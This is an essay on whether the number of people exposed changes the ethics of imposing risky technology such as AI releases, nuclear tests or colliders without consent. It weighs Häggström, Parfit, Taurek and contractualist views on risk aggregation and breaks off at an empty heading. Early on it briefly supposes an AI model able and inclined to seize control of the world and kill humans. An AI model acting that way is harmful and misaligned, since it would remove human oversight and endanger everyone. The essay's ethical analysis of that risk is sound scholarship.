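# Does the number of people affected change the ethics of imposing a powerful technology without consent?

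## The question, and what has to be held fixed to answer it

The ethics of risk is the study of when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. Its standard examples involve few people, such as a drunk driver speeding past a pedestrian or a man playing Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. But a nuclear test, a project to cool the planet or the release of a powerful AI system can endanger millions of people, or everyone alive, and a handful of officials or executives may make the decision. Philosophers disagree about whether that scale matters in itself. If each person's chance of harm stays the same, is it worse to expose a billion people than four, and do the billion have a stronger claim to a say in the decision?

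In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagined a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. They reach a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then considered Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. In the worst case, the model would be able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and perhaps to kill them all. Häggström dated the paper 6 August 2025 and treated the release as a hypothetical future event. OpenAI released the model a day later, introducing it in *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025).

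Häggström listed three differences between the cases. The risk in the taxi story has a known probability, while nobody has a reliable one for the release of a new AI model. The release puts eight billion lives at stake instead of four. And the driver asked for permission, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström wrote that all three "point in the same direction", toward Altman having an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver. The claim to be tested, which covers only stakes and permission, is that a duty of restraint grows when more lives are at risk and grows again when nobody has asked the people who bear the risk.

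In a blog post announcing the paper *With great power comes great responsibility* (2025), Häggström called the AI companies' conduct a "unilateral moral trespass against humanity". Insiders now make the same complaint. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

### What changes between the taxi and the release

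*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) adopts a definition on which imposing a risk means creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else, whether or not it happens. Its main example comes from Chandler, Arizona, where Google tested self-driving taxis on public streets. One of the cars nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part in a trial. The cars never injured the boy or his parents, but testing them there still imposed a risk on the family.

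The individual risk, *p*, is the probability that a given exposed person suffers the harm. The number exposed, *N*, includes everyone who bears the risk, whether or not they are harmed. Expected harm is the average number of people harmed, which is *p* multiplied by *N* when everyone faces the same risk. In the taxi example, *p* is 0.01 and *N* is 4, so the expected harm is 0.04 deaths.

How people's risks are correlated also matters. The taxi is a case of shared risk, because one event kills either everyone exposed or no one. Risks are independent when harm to one person doesn't affect whether another is harmed. The risks in Chandler are close to independent, since a car that hits a pedestrian on one street doesn't affect a pedestrian on the next, but a fault in software that every car runs would make the residents' risks somewhat correlated.

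The table keeps *p* at one in a million and lets *N* grow.

| People exposed (*N*) | Expected deaths | If the risk is independent: chance that anyone dies | If the risk is shared: chance that everyone exposed dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000004 | about 4 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% | 1 in a million |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | practically certain | 1 in a million |

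Each person's own risk is the same in every row. With eight billion people and independent risks, the death toll would almost certainly be within 300 of 8,000. With a shared risk, almost certainly nobody would die, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that everybody would. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases, the figure Häggström calculates for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks the two cases differ morally must therefore be responding to something other than *p*, *N* or their product.

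The bottom row also differs from the others because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to respond to it. After one that kills a million people, billions of others can still rescue the injured, compensate the families and change the rules. Going from many people to all people therefore changes more than *N*, and an argument that works only for "all" doesn't support the view that numbers matter in general.

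Häggström's comparison also varies the benefit. He acknowledges that five minutes is trivial next to the good GPT-5 might do, but this complicates his claim that the difference in stakes favours restraint. A larger *N* can increase both the benefit and the harm of a release, so the number of people affected is not enough to show whether caution is warranted without knowing how benefit and harm grow relative to each other.

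No one knows *p* in the AI case either. Häggström puts the current risk of extinction from AI in double-digit percentages. According to Fortune, Anthropic's head of alignment gives it more than a 10% chance within the next decade. Others would put it far lower. If someone objects to the release because she thinks *p* is 20%, but wouldn't object if she thought it was one in a billion, she is objecting to the size of the risk, and her objection would also apply to a taxi ride that risky.

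It also matters whether *p* applies to a single act or a whole programme. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. If each developer treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, the risks would accumulate, and by the thirty-fifth release extinction would be more likely than survival. A fair comparison is therefore between two single acts or two whole programmes.

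The relevant probability is the one that the evidence supports when the decision is made. Häggström's historical precedent is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first detonation of a nuclear weapon. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found ignition very unlikely, but closed their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it then, and the harmless outcome does not show that they were entitled to run the test. Likewise, the fact that GPT-5's release did not end the world does not show that its developer was entitled to release it.

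A cleaner test of number would compare a taxi driver who jumps the bridge without asking anyone with a bus driver who does the same with sixty people on board. Suppose that in both vehicles each person has a 1% risk of death, a crash kills everyone, and each passenger stands to save five minutes. Then only *N* differs, so if the bus driver acts worse, or owes his passengers something the taxi driver does not owe his, the number of people is the reason.

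Permission can be isolated too. Nobody asked the friend who was asleep during the game of Russian roulette, and his complaint about that doesn't depend on anyone else being affected. Altman's failure to ask eight billion people doesn't by itself show that numbers strengthen the case for asking, because failing to ask one person may already be a wrong of the same kind.

### Permissible and legitimate

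A driver who jumps the bridge unasked seems to act wrongly in two ways, by taking a stupid risk and by taking it for people who were entitled to refuse it. The first concerns whether the act is permissible, and the second whether the decision is legitimate. An act is permissible if it is not morally wrong. A decision is legitimate if it is made by someone with the right to make it for the people it affects, whether or not it is a good decision. A unilateral decision is one that a single person, firm or state makes without authorisation from the others it affects, so its legitimacy is open to question.

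An act can be permissible but not legitimate, or the reverse. Suppose a night watchman sees that a dam is about to burst and cannot reach anyone with authority over the river. He opens the gates, which saves a town but puts a few campers downstream in slight danger. Few people would say he acted wrongly, even though nobody with the right to decide for the campers has done so. His act is permissible but not legitimate. Now suppose a city holds a fair referendum and abolishes the speed limits outside its schools, which saves drivers a few minutes a week and kills several children a year. The decision is legitimate because the voters had the right to set the limits, but it is still wrong.

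Political philosophers make a similar distinction about whole states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Philip Pettit holds that a state is just if its social order protects everyone's freedom, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can therefore be either one without the other. John Rawls agreed that a legitimate state can be unjust, but held that just institutions are necessarily legitimate.

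Iñigo González-Ricoy (2017) argues in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition* that a decision can be both legitimate and wrong. He considers a citizen who believes that policy A ought to become law and that the majority's choice ought to become law, and then sees the majority choose B. Her beliefs are consistent, he argues, because she is applying two principles at different levels, one about which policy is right and one about who may settle the matter when people disagree. Part of the case for the second principle is that citizens have a right to "democratically do wrong". However, González-Ricoy restricts the argument to decisions that affect only the members of the community that votes, and sets aside war and greenhouse gas emissions. A national vote to allow a technology with worldwide risks also falls outside it. Such a vote might bind the country's own outvoted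 citizens while giving foreigners no reason to accept the result.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses "legitimate" in a sociological sense, in which power is legitimate when the people under it recognise it as justified. It distinguishes legitimacy from alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely, and cites social media as a case where the two diverged. That distinction is useful, but public acceptance of an action is also different from having a right to take it. People who have never heard of an experiment will not protest against it, but their silence does not give the experimenters a right to proceed.

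Whether an act can be permissible and illegitimate at once is disputed. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the residents of Chandler were wronged even though the cars left them unhurt, because the companies held unchecked power over their safety. The companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona, where the rules were laxer, and no procedure required anyone to consult the people on the streets. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that imposing a risk through such domination is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. If they are right, many illegitimate impositions of risk are wrong for that reason. Drawing on Pettit, they count power as arbitrary when its holder can use it at will and with impunity. The watchman's power is probably not arbitrary in this sense, because the watchman acts in response to an emergency and will have to answer for it in the morning. An executive who faces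 neither constraint is harder to excuse. But the argument depends on how much power the decision-maker has over each person, so it applies in full even when only one person is at risk.

### The number able to act

*N* is the number of people a decision affects. It can vary independently of *n*, the number of actors in a position to make that decision. One government may be able to endanger the whole world, while thousands of gardeners could each plant the weed that ruins one neighbour's lawn. If each actor independently goes ahead with probability *q*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 5%, a single actor will probably hold back, but with fourteen actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is slightly more than 50%.

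*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this creates a problem even among people who want only the common good. Each actor estimates the value of a project, with some random error, and proceeds if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful, most actors will see that, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic of them. The highest estimate in a group tends to be too high, and more so in larger groups. For the same reason, the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who has most overrated the prize. In the paper's example, the project's true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, so each actor has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that someone proceeds is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty, the number of nations in the paper's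 story about cooling the planet with sulfate aerosols. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. It is a reason against acting alone on one's own judgement, and it does not depend on *N*, the number of people affected. That number may determine how much harm a mistake does, but the mechanism is the same when one player on a sports team spoils the coach's surprise party.

The curse can be remedied without consulting the people affected, so it is a different problem from the lack of permission. An actor can correct for it privately by estimating the project's value on the assumption that everyone else able to carry it out has judged it a bad idea. In one version of the model, two actors should each proceed only if they estimate the value to be at least 0.54, and four actors only if they estimate it to be at least 1. The group can also let one member decide. Even a rule that the tallest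 member decides would lift the curse, because the decision would no longer fall to whoever is most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom favour a project that almost all of the millions affected oppose. They grant that a vote among everyone affected might seem morally better than a vote among the three, but they leave the question open.

They also consider the objection that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. An online reply makes the same objection in its title, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the reasoning but thinks existing institutions already limit the curse in many fields. A chemist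 who is too hopeful about a new molecule does little damage, because the molecule must go through years of drug trials before it reaches patients. The curse is a problem, he argues, where no such protection exists, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. *N* matters again here, because a large technology company can bring a product to so many people at once that regulators are unlikely to undo it if it proves popular but harmful. Armstrong concludes that such a company should examine its own optimism more carefully than a small one needs to.

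The number of actors able to act also limits what one actor's caution can achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI laboratories and compares restraint by one laboratory with a rule that binds them all. When one laboratory slows its research to the level the rule would require, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk of catastrophe falls 27% as much as it would under the rule. This gives some force to the familiar excuse that if we do not build it, someone else will. Häggström thinks this reasoning is likely among the AI companies' motives, but replies that explaining a behaviour does not excuse it. The model is compatible with his reply, since 27% of the reduction is still a good deal of risk to spare other people.

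## Adding up expected harm

The simplest argument that numbers matter has three premises. Each person's death counts for as much as anyone else's. The harms of different people's deaths add up, so two deaths are twice as bad as one. And a chance of death counts in proportion to its probability, so a 1% chance of killing someone is a hundredth as bad as killing them for certain. So the case against an act grows with its expected harm, *pN*, where *p* is each person's risk of death and *N* is the number of people exposed. If *p* stays fixed, exposing a thousand times as many people is a thousand times as bad.

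The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Innumerate ethics* (1978) that someone who cares equally about everyone must care about each additional person, and so has more reason to save five strangers than to save one.

Häggström multiplies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from GPT-5 by eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

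Physicists had a similar dispute a generation earlier. Around 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, a bound they called "safe and stringent". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) multiplied that figure by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that the collider would never have won political approval if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that a risk with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. The leader of a safety panel at CERN,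 the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

Kent stresses that the figure of 2 in 100 million was an upper bound, not an estimate. If current physics is right, the true risk was zero. He argues that this bound alone could not reassure anyone who would object to 120 certain deaths.

Kent also compared the collider with nuclear waste. British policy did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. To keep expected deaths at that level, the risk of a collider disaster that would kill all six billion people must be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly set a far looser limit for the first atomic bomb tests. He would have cancelled them if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive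 in 1945, that limit allowed nearly 7,000 expected deaths. The physicist Hans Bethe suspected that Compton had made up the three-in-a-million figure.

### Why small chances count

A one-in-a-million chance can matter when it affects enough people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) lists ignoring such small chances among the mistakes people make in "moral mathematics". One of his examples is voting. Suppose that a vote in a large marginal state has a 1-in-100-million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and that the result will affect 200 million Americans. The expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is the average benefit per American, multiplied by 200 million and divided by 100 million, or twice the average benefit. Voting is then worthwhile if the average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

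Parfit grants that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but says a nuclear engineer who ignored the same chance of killing a million people would be making a serious error. Small chances also add up when people take them often. If each of a hundred reactors has a thousand components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, the operators run that risk a million times in ten days. By then a catastrophe is more likely than not. Parfit concludes that large numbers "roughly cancel out the smallness of the chance".

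This is a strong argument against any rule that dismisses a risk based on *p* alone. It supports exact proportionality less strongly, since someone could take the engineer's risk very seriously without agreeing that it is exactly as bad as one certain death.

### When benefits grow as well

Suppose that each of *N* exposed people gains a benefit *b* and bears a probability *p* of a loss *h*. The total net value is *N*(*b* − *ph*). The number of people changes the size of this total but not its sign, which depends on whether *b* is greater than *ph*, so the decision to go ahead is the same for four people as for eight billion. A bus driver who jumps the rising bridge with sixty people on board does fifteen times as much expected harm as a taxi driver with four, but both jumps are wrong because saving five minutes is not worth a 1% chance of death to anyone in either vehicle.

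*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI that speeds up economic growth. The planner compares welfare without the AI to welfare with the AI multiplied by the chance of survival. Population size does not enter the formula directly, though the population growth rate can affect how much weight the future gets.

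The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. Suppose AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the planner discounts future welfare at 3% a year. With a coefficient of 1, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of extinction. With 1.5, the limit is 0.28% (one sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%), and with 2 it is about 1 in 87,000. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of how individuals behave. Raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 therefore lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of nearly 40,000, while doubling the population does not change it.

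*N* cancels only if the benefits grow in proportion to the number of people at risk, and often they do not. GPT-5 was meant to serve many millions of customers, but according to Häggström its release put eight billion people at risk. If 800 million people use a product that endangers everyone, each user must gain ten times as much as if everyone used it to balance the same individual risk. If the benefit is a fixed sum, such as one firm's profit, doubling *N* halves the acceptable *p*.

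Kent faced the objection that he had counted the collider's possible victims but not its benefits. He thought this partly fair, but replied that people who would refuse to trade 120 certain deaths for the collider's discoveries have already taken those discoveries into account. He added that benefits might make a risk worth taking but could never make it negligible.

### What a precaution is worth

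The number of people affected matters more clearly when the decision-maker can also pay to make the technology safer. Suppose a technology gives each exposed person a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, and a safety study would halve that risk to 1 in 200,000. The study would prevent 0.005 expected deaths if 1,000 people are exposed, and 5,000 if a billion are.

The economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, the study is worth $50 per person exposed, or $50,000 for the thousand people and $50 billion for the billion. If it costs $1 million regardless of how many people are exposed, it is worth doing when that number exceeds 20,000. Seat belts have no such threshold, because each extra passenger needs another belt.

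A study of a project's dangers reduces the risk only if the people in charge would cancel or redesign the project on learning that it was dangerous. Kent thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on the Brookhaven risk a good deal before the full experiment ran.

Jones applies the $10 million figure to AI and finds that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The value per person again does not depend on *N*. But much safety research costs the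 same whether it protects ten million people or eight billion, so its cost per person falls as the population grows.

Unlike the study's price, the harm from delay may grow with *N*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for moving quickly in many scenarios, partly because people are dying now whom advanced AI might save. Häggström quotes his figure of 170,000 deaths a day in a critical reply, *Full speed ahead!*. Suppose the technology in the example would save one person in a million each year. A study that delayed it by five years would then lose as many lives as it saved, whether the population was a thousand or a billion. So the study's price matters less as the population grows, but the length of the delay matters just as much.

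### Headaches, long shots and future people

If harms of every size add up, then preventing enough headaches is better than saving a life. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) points out that many people find this incredible. The objection is at least as troublesome for defenders of a risky technology as for its opponents. An invention that saves five minutes for each of eight billion people saves about 76,000 years, or some 950 lifetimes of eighty years. If small benefits add up without limit, a convenience like this could justify hundreds of deaths.

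An opponent of the technology can reject that sum and still add deaths to deaths, but she then has to decide whether a small risk of death is more like a death or more like a headache. Francis imagines a choice between saving one hundred Texans from certain death and sparing eight million New Yorkers a 1-in-10,000 chance that all of them will be killed. Sparing the New Yorkers saves 800 expected lives, against 100 for the Texans. But if each New Yorker's risk counts as a trivial harm, no number of such risks can outweigh the Texans' deaths. Francis argues that the New Yorkers should come first because each of them could lose their life, however unlikely that is. Philosophers who refuse to add up different people's claims at all would consider only each individual's objections.

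Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore tiny benefits to very many people. But he admitted that the case for counting tiny chances is stronger, because one can plausibly deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit at all, but not that a very small chance is still a chance.

Proportional weighting also has problems when a tiny probability is multiplied by enormous stakes. The classic case is Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Häggström observes that crossing a street carries some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. He puts that chance above 10⁻³⁰. If the stakes are high enough, proportional weighting would forbid crossing the street. He therefore gives the figure of 8,000 deaths "very serious weight"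 but declines to conclude from that calculation alone that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is forbidden.

Giving up proportional weighting does not remove the difficulty, as the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose you can save one life for certain, or swap this for a 99% chance of saving a thousand. The swap looks good, and so does each one after it, which again multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the lives by a thousand. After 1,375 swaps, you have less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving anybody. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it endorses every swap, and "timid" if it lets you at some point turn down a vastly larger prize to avoid a slightly lower chance of winning. Neither is attractive, and the only other option is to deny that a series of improvements must end in something better.

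Some philosophers propose ignoring outcomes that are improbable enough, which *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) calls "discounting". This would help moral theories that forbid certain acts absolutely, since almost anything a person does has some tiny chance of breaking an absolute rule. But Parfit's reactors are a problem for discounting, because the risk from each component can fall below the cut-off while the industry as a whole is nearly certain to have a disaster. A discounter must therefore explain whether the cut-off applies to a component, a plant or an industry.

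These puzzles arise only when a risk is both shared and very improbable. When very many people face independent risks, some deaths are practically certain. The puzzles are a serious problem for judging colliders, but they give an AI developer little defense if Häggström is right that the risk of extinction is above 10%.

Counting future people makes the totals far larger. Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate is that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. Including them would raise the expected loss from a one-in-a-million extinction risk from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. Kent similarly estimated 10¹⁷ future lives, assuming a population of ten billion with hundred-year lifespans for a billion years, and found that this would tighten his limit on collider risk to 10⁻²² per year. He conceded that it is hard to say who suffers this loss, since people who never exist cannot lose anything. Future people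 add to the total this way only if nobody survives to rebuild the population. Counting them could make killing everyone far worse than killing almost everyone, but it does not show that endangering a billion people is worse than endangering a thousand.

Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. But he now considers it an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI. Critics dispute the view and its arithmetic, and he sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when an AI might kill everyone alive by 2030.

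### The Faust parameter

Another approach is to name a maximum acceptable risk directly. In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". The answers he hoped for included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the true quantum theory of gravity.

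Häggström treats the 2% more broadly, as the level of extinction risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. Some readers also took it for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that he had meant only the risk he would tolerate. He then separately estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, also at about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

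A 2% chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths, but Aaronson's definition doesn't include *N*. Leaving it out makes sense if everyone shares the answers as well as the risk, and values the answers as highly as he does. Someone with no interest in the Riemann hypothesis would face the same 2% risk and get much less in return. The 2% is about seven times the 0.28% that Growiec and Prettner calculate for a coefficient of 1.5, though their planner accepts the risk for economic growth, not knowledge.

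Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. His main objection is that the risks accumulate if each new model is allowed its own 2%. This objection does not apply to Aaronson's original bargain, which offers one set of answers for one total risk. To keep that total at 2% over thirty-five releases, each release could carry a risk of about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700, and releases by rival companies would count toward the same 2%.

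## What each exposed person can object to

Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths is the sum of the risks to eight billion people. Some philosophers think such a total carries no weight because no single person suffers it, and that whoever imposes a risk must justify it to each exposed person separately. On this view, exposing more people means that more people have an objection, but it may not give any of them a stronger one.

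The best-known defence of this position is John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). As Lawlor recounts in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Taurek imagined six people who need the same life-saving drug. David needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance of living. "Suffering is not additive in this way," he wrote. However many people have a minor headache, their headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. The philosopher John Sanders points out that, on this reasoning, someone who can save either one person or ten billion should also toss a coin, unless she has a special reason to care more about one side.

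Numbers can still matter to the six people without anyone adding up their deaths. Suppose they agree on a rule before they know which of them will need the whole supply. A rule of saving the five gives each person a five-in-six chance of living, compared with one in two under the coin toss, so each has a selfish reason to prefer it. Francis credits Michael Otsuka with suggesting that an opponent of aggregation could defend policies of saving the greater number this way. But the size of the group counts here only because it changes each person's odds, so if the odds stay fixed as the group grows, nobody gains a new reason to prefer one rule to another.

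Taurek went further than most critics of aggregation would. Parfit restated one of Taurek's arguments as a choice between saving X's life and saving Y's arm. Y need not give up his arm to save X, and Taurek denied that anyone else has a duty to choose differently, so a third party need not save X's life either. Some would reply that Y would lose an arm by saving X, while the third party would lose nothing. Taurek rejected that reply, which left him with little to say about how much each person stands to lose.

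T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), centres on those losses. An act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrong acts on this theory have in common that nobody can justify them to others. Each person objects on her own behalf, and a contractualist compares the objections one at a time.

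*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering extremely painful electric shocks after an accident in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but none has a complaint nearly as serious as his, so the rescuers should stop the broadcast. When the strongest complaints on each side are equally serious, Scanlon lets numbers break the tie, so he would save five people rather than David alone.

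### One child and a hundred million

Jones is certain to suffer, but a new technology usually gives each person only a chance of harm. Contractualists disagree about what someone in that position can complain of. On the ex ante view, which Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar defend, a person's complaint depends on her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. On the ex post view, it depends on the harm that people will in fact suffer, even if nobody can yet say who they are. Scanlon first defended the ex post view, as Suikkanen notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. He later changed his mind and credited Frick, according to Rüger (2018) in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. Rüger, who favours an amended ex post view, has since published a survey article, *Contractualism and Risk* (2025).

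In a standard test case, which Francis takes from Frick, 100 million children face a serious but nonfatal disease. A vaccine would protect them, but it gives each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, so it would kill about 100 of them. If the disease is bad enough, the vaccine is still worth the risk for each child.

Frick begins with a doctor who has only one child to consider. She should give the vaccine because it is in the child's interest. Vaccinating a second child in the same position does not make the first child worse off, and the same is true of the third child and of the hundred-millionth. No one acquires an objection that the first child lacked, so the doctor may vaccinate them all. Afterwards she can tell every family, including those whose children died, that she did what was best for their child on the evidence she had. Whether anyone owes the bereaved families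 compensation is a separate question. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) addresses that question for people who suffer severe harm, through no fault of their own, from activities that greatly benefit society.

Rüger examines a harsher version of the case, also from Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other leaves 999 in 1,000 children well and fails for the rest, who die. If a life in full health is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and the safer one 8. Frick would give the riskier vaccine to a single child, and therefore to all one million, though about 1,000 of them would die.

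This is the clearest argument that scale makes no moral difference, but it assumes that every new child is in the same position as the first. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that people differ in their attitudes to risk, so some could reasonably reject a level of risk that the ex ante view allows. A larger group is more likely to include such a person, so *N* could matter even on the ex ante view, but only because people differ.

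On the ex post view, *N* matters because a larger *N* makes a victim more likely. With independent risks of one in a million, a death is unlikely among a thousand children but practically certain among 100 million. Some child will then have the complaint that the vaccine killed her, which is graver than any complaint a child would have about merely catching the disease. So on this view it would be wrong for the doctors to vaccinate. Once a death is practically certain, adding more children increases the number of victims but doesn't make any victim's complaint graver.

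For smaller groups, an ex post theorist can discount the victim's complaint by the chance that there will be no victim. Suppose that every unvaccinated child would catch the disease, and that catching it is a tenth as bad as dying. On this view, the vaccine is permissible in a town of 100,000 children, where the chance that at least one child dies from it is about 9.5%, but wrong in a town of 110,000, where the chance is about 10.4%. Yet each child has the same risk and the same benefit in both towns.

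Steuwer uses a case like this to argue that the ex post view is absurd. Every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted groundwater unless the authorities release a chemical. The chemical gives each resident an independent 1-in-40-million risk of death. Across the state's 40 million people, the chance that somebody dies from it is about 63%. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, the chance is slightly over 1%. On the ex post view, the state government could therefore wrong someone by releasing the chemical, while local governments doing the same for the same people would wrong nobody. Steuwer asks who the wronged person could be.

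James Lenman, another contractualist, does think that scale matters in this way. He argues that an individual may go for a drive partly because the risk she imposes is very small. A government that sets speed limits must meet a stricter standard, in his view, because a small risk spread over a very large population makes some injuries statistically certain. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, replies that driving at 40 miles an hour is just as dangerous whether we are asking what one driver owes to others or what limit the law should set. She makes the same point about a flu vaccine that kills one recipient in a million. If ten million people receive it, "one in a million" and "ten deaths" describe the same act. She is right that redescribing an act can't change whether it is permissible, but vaccinating ten million people is a different act from vaccinating one, so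 her example does not show that the two are equally easy to justify.

On the ex post view, the number of people exposed to a shared risk doesn't matter. Steuwer imagines a gas with a 1-in-40-million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in California. On average it kills one person, as 40 million separate risks of the same size would. But the chance that anyone dies is only 1 in 40 million with the gas, compared with 63% with the separate risks, and doubling the state's population wouldn't change the gas's figure. An ex post theorist who goes by the strongest discounted complaint should therefore find the gas much easier to justify than the separate risks. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to support Häggström's claim with the ex post view, because extinction is a shared risk, and exposing eight billion people to it makes a victim no more likely than exposing four.

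### Luckless or doomed

Defenders of the ex post view reply to Frick's argument about the single child that a guardian who knew everything about the 100 million children would know which ones the vaccine would kill, and would refuse it for those children. So, they argue, as the doctor adds one child after another, she eventually reaches a child for whom the vaccine is a mistake.

Steuwer thinks this reply works only if something about the child already determines that the vaccine would kill her, such as a gene that makes it lethal. A child with the gene is doomed if she gets the vaccine, so she can object to certain death even though nobody yet knows who she is. If a random mutation causes the deaths, nothing determines in advance who will die. The guardian could know every fact about the children and still think the vaccine a good bet for each. Steuwer calls the victims in this case luckless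 and considers their complaints weaker, because things could easily have gone well for them.

To support the distinction, Steuwer repeats a story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. At an Allied air base in the South Pacific during the Second World War, pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots, chosen by lot, would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would have stayed behind. This would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival, but the plan was rejected. Steuwer attributes this to people's objection to sending someone to certain death, even when the alternative is worse odds for everyone. Nir Eyal has suggested instead that the reason was that the commanders would have been killing the pilots themselves, rather than leaving that to the enemy.

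On Steuwer's view, *N* can matter even if *p* is fixed. If one child in a million has the lethal gene, a group of 100 million almost certainly includes some doomed children, while a group of ten almost certainly includes none. But if the deaths are truly random, the size of the group makes no difference. So whether *N* matters depends on how the vaccine kills, which doctors may not know. Rüger doubts that truly random events exist, and if they don't, every child the vaccine kills was doomed.

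### Known and unknown victims

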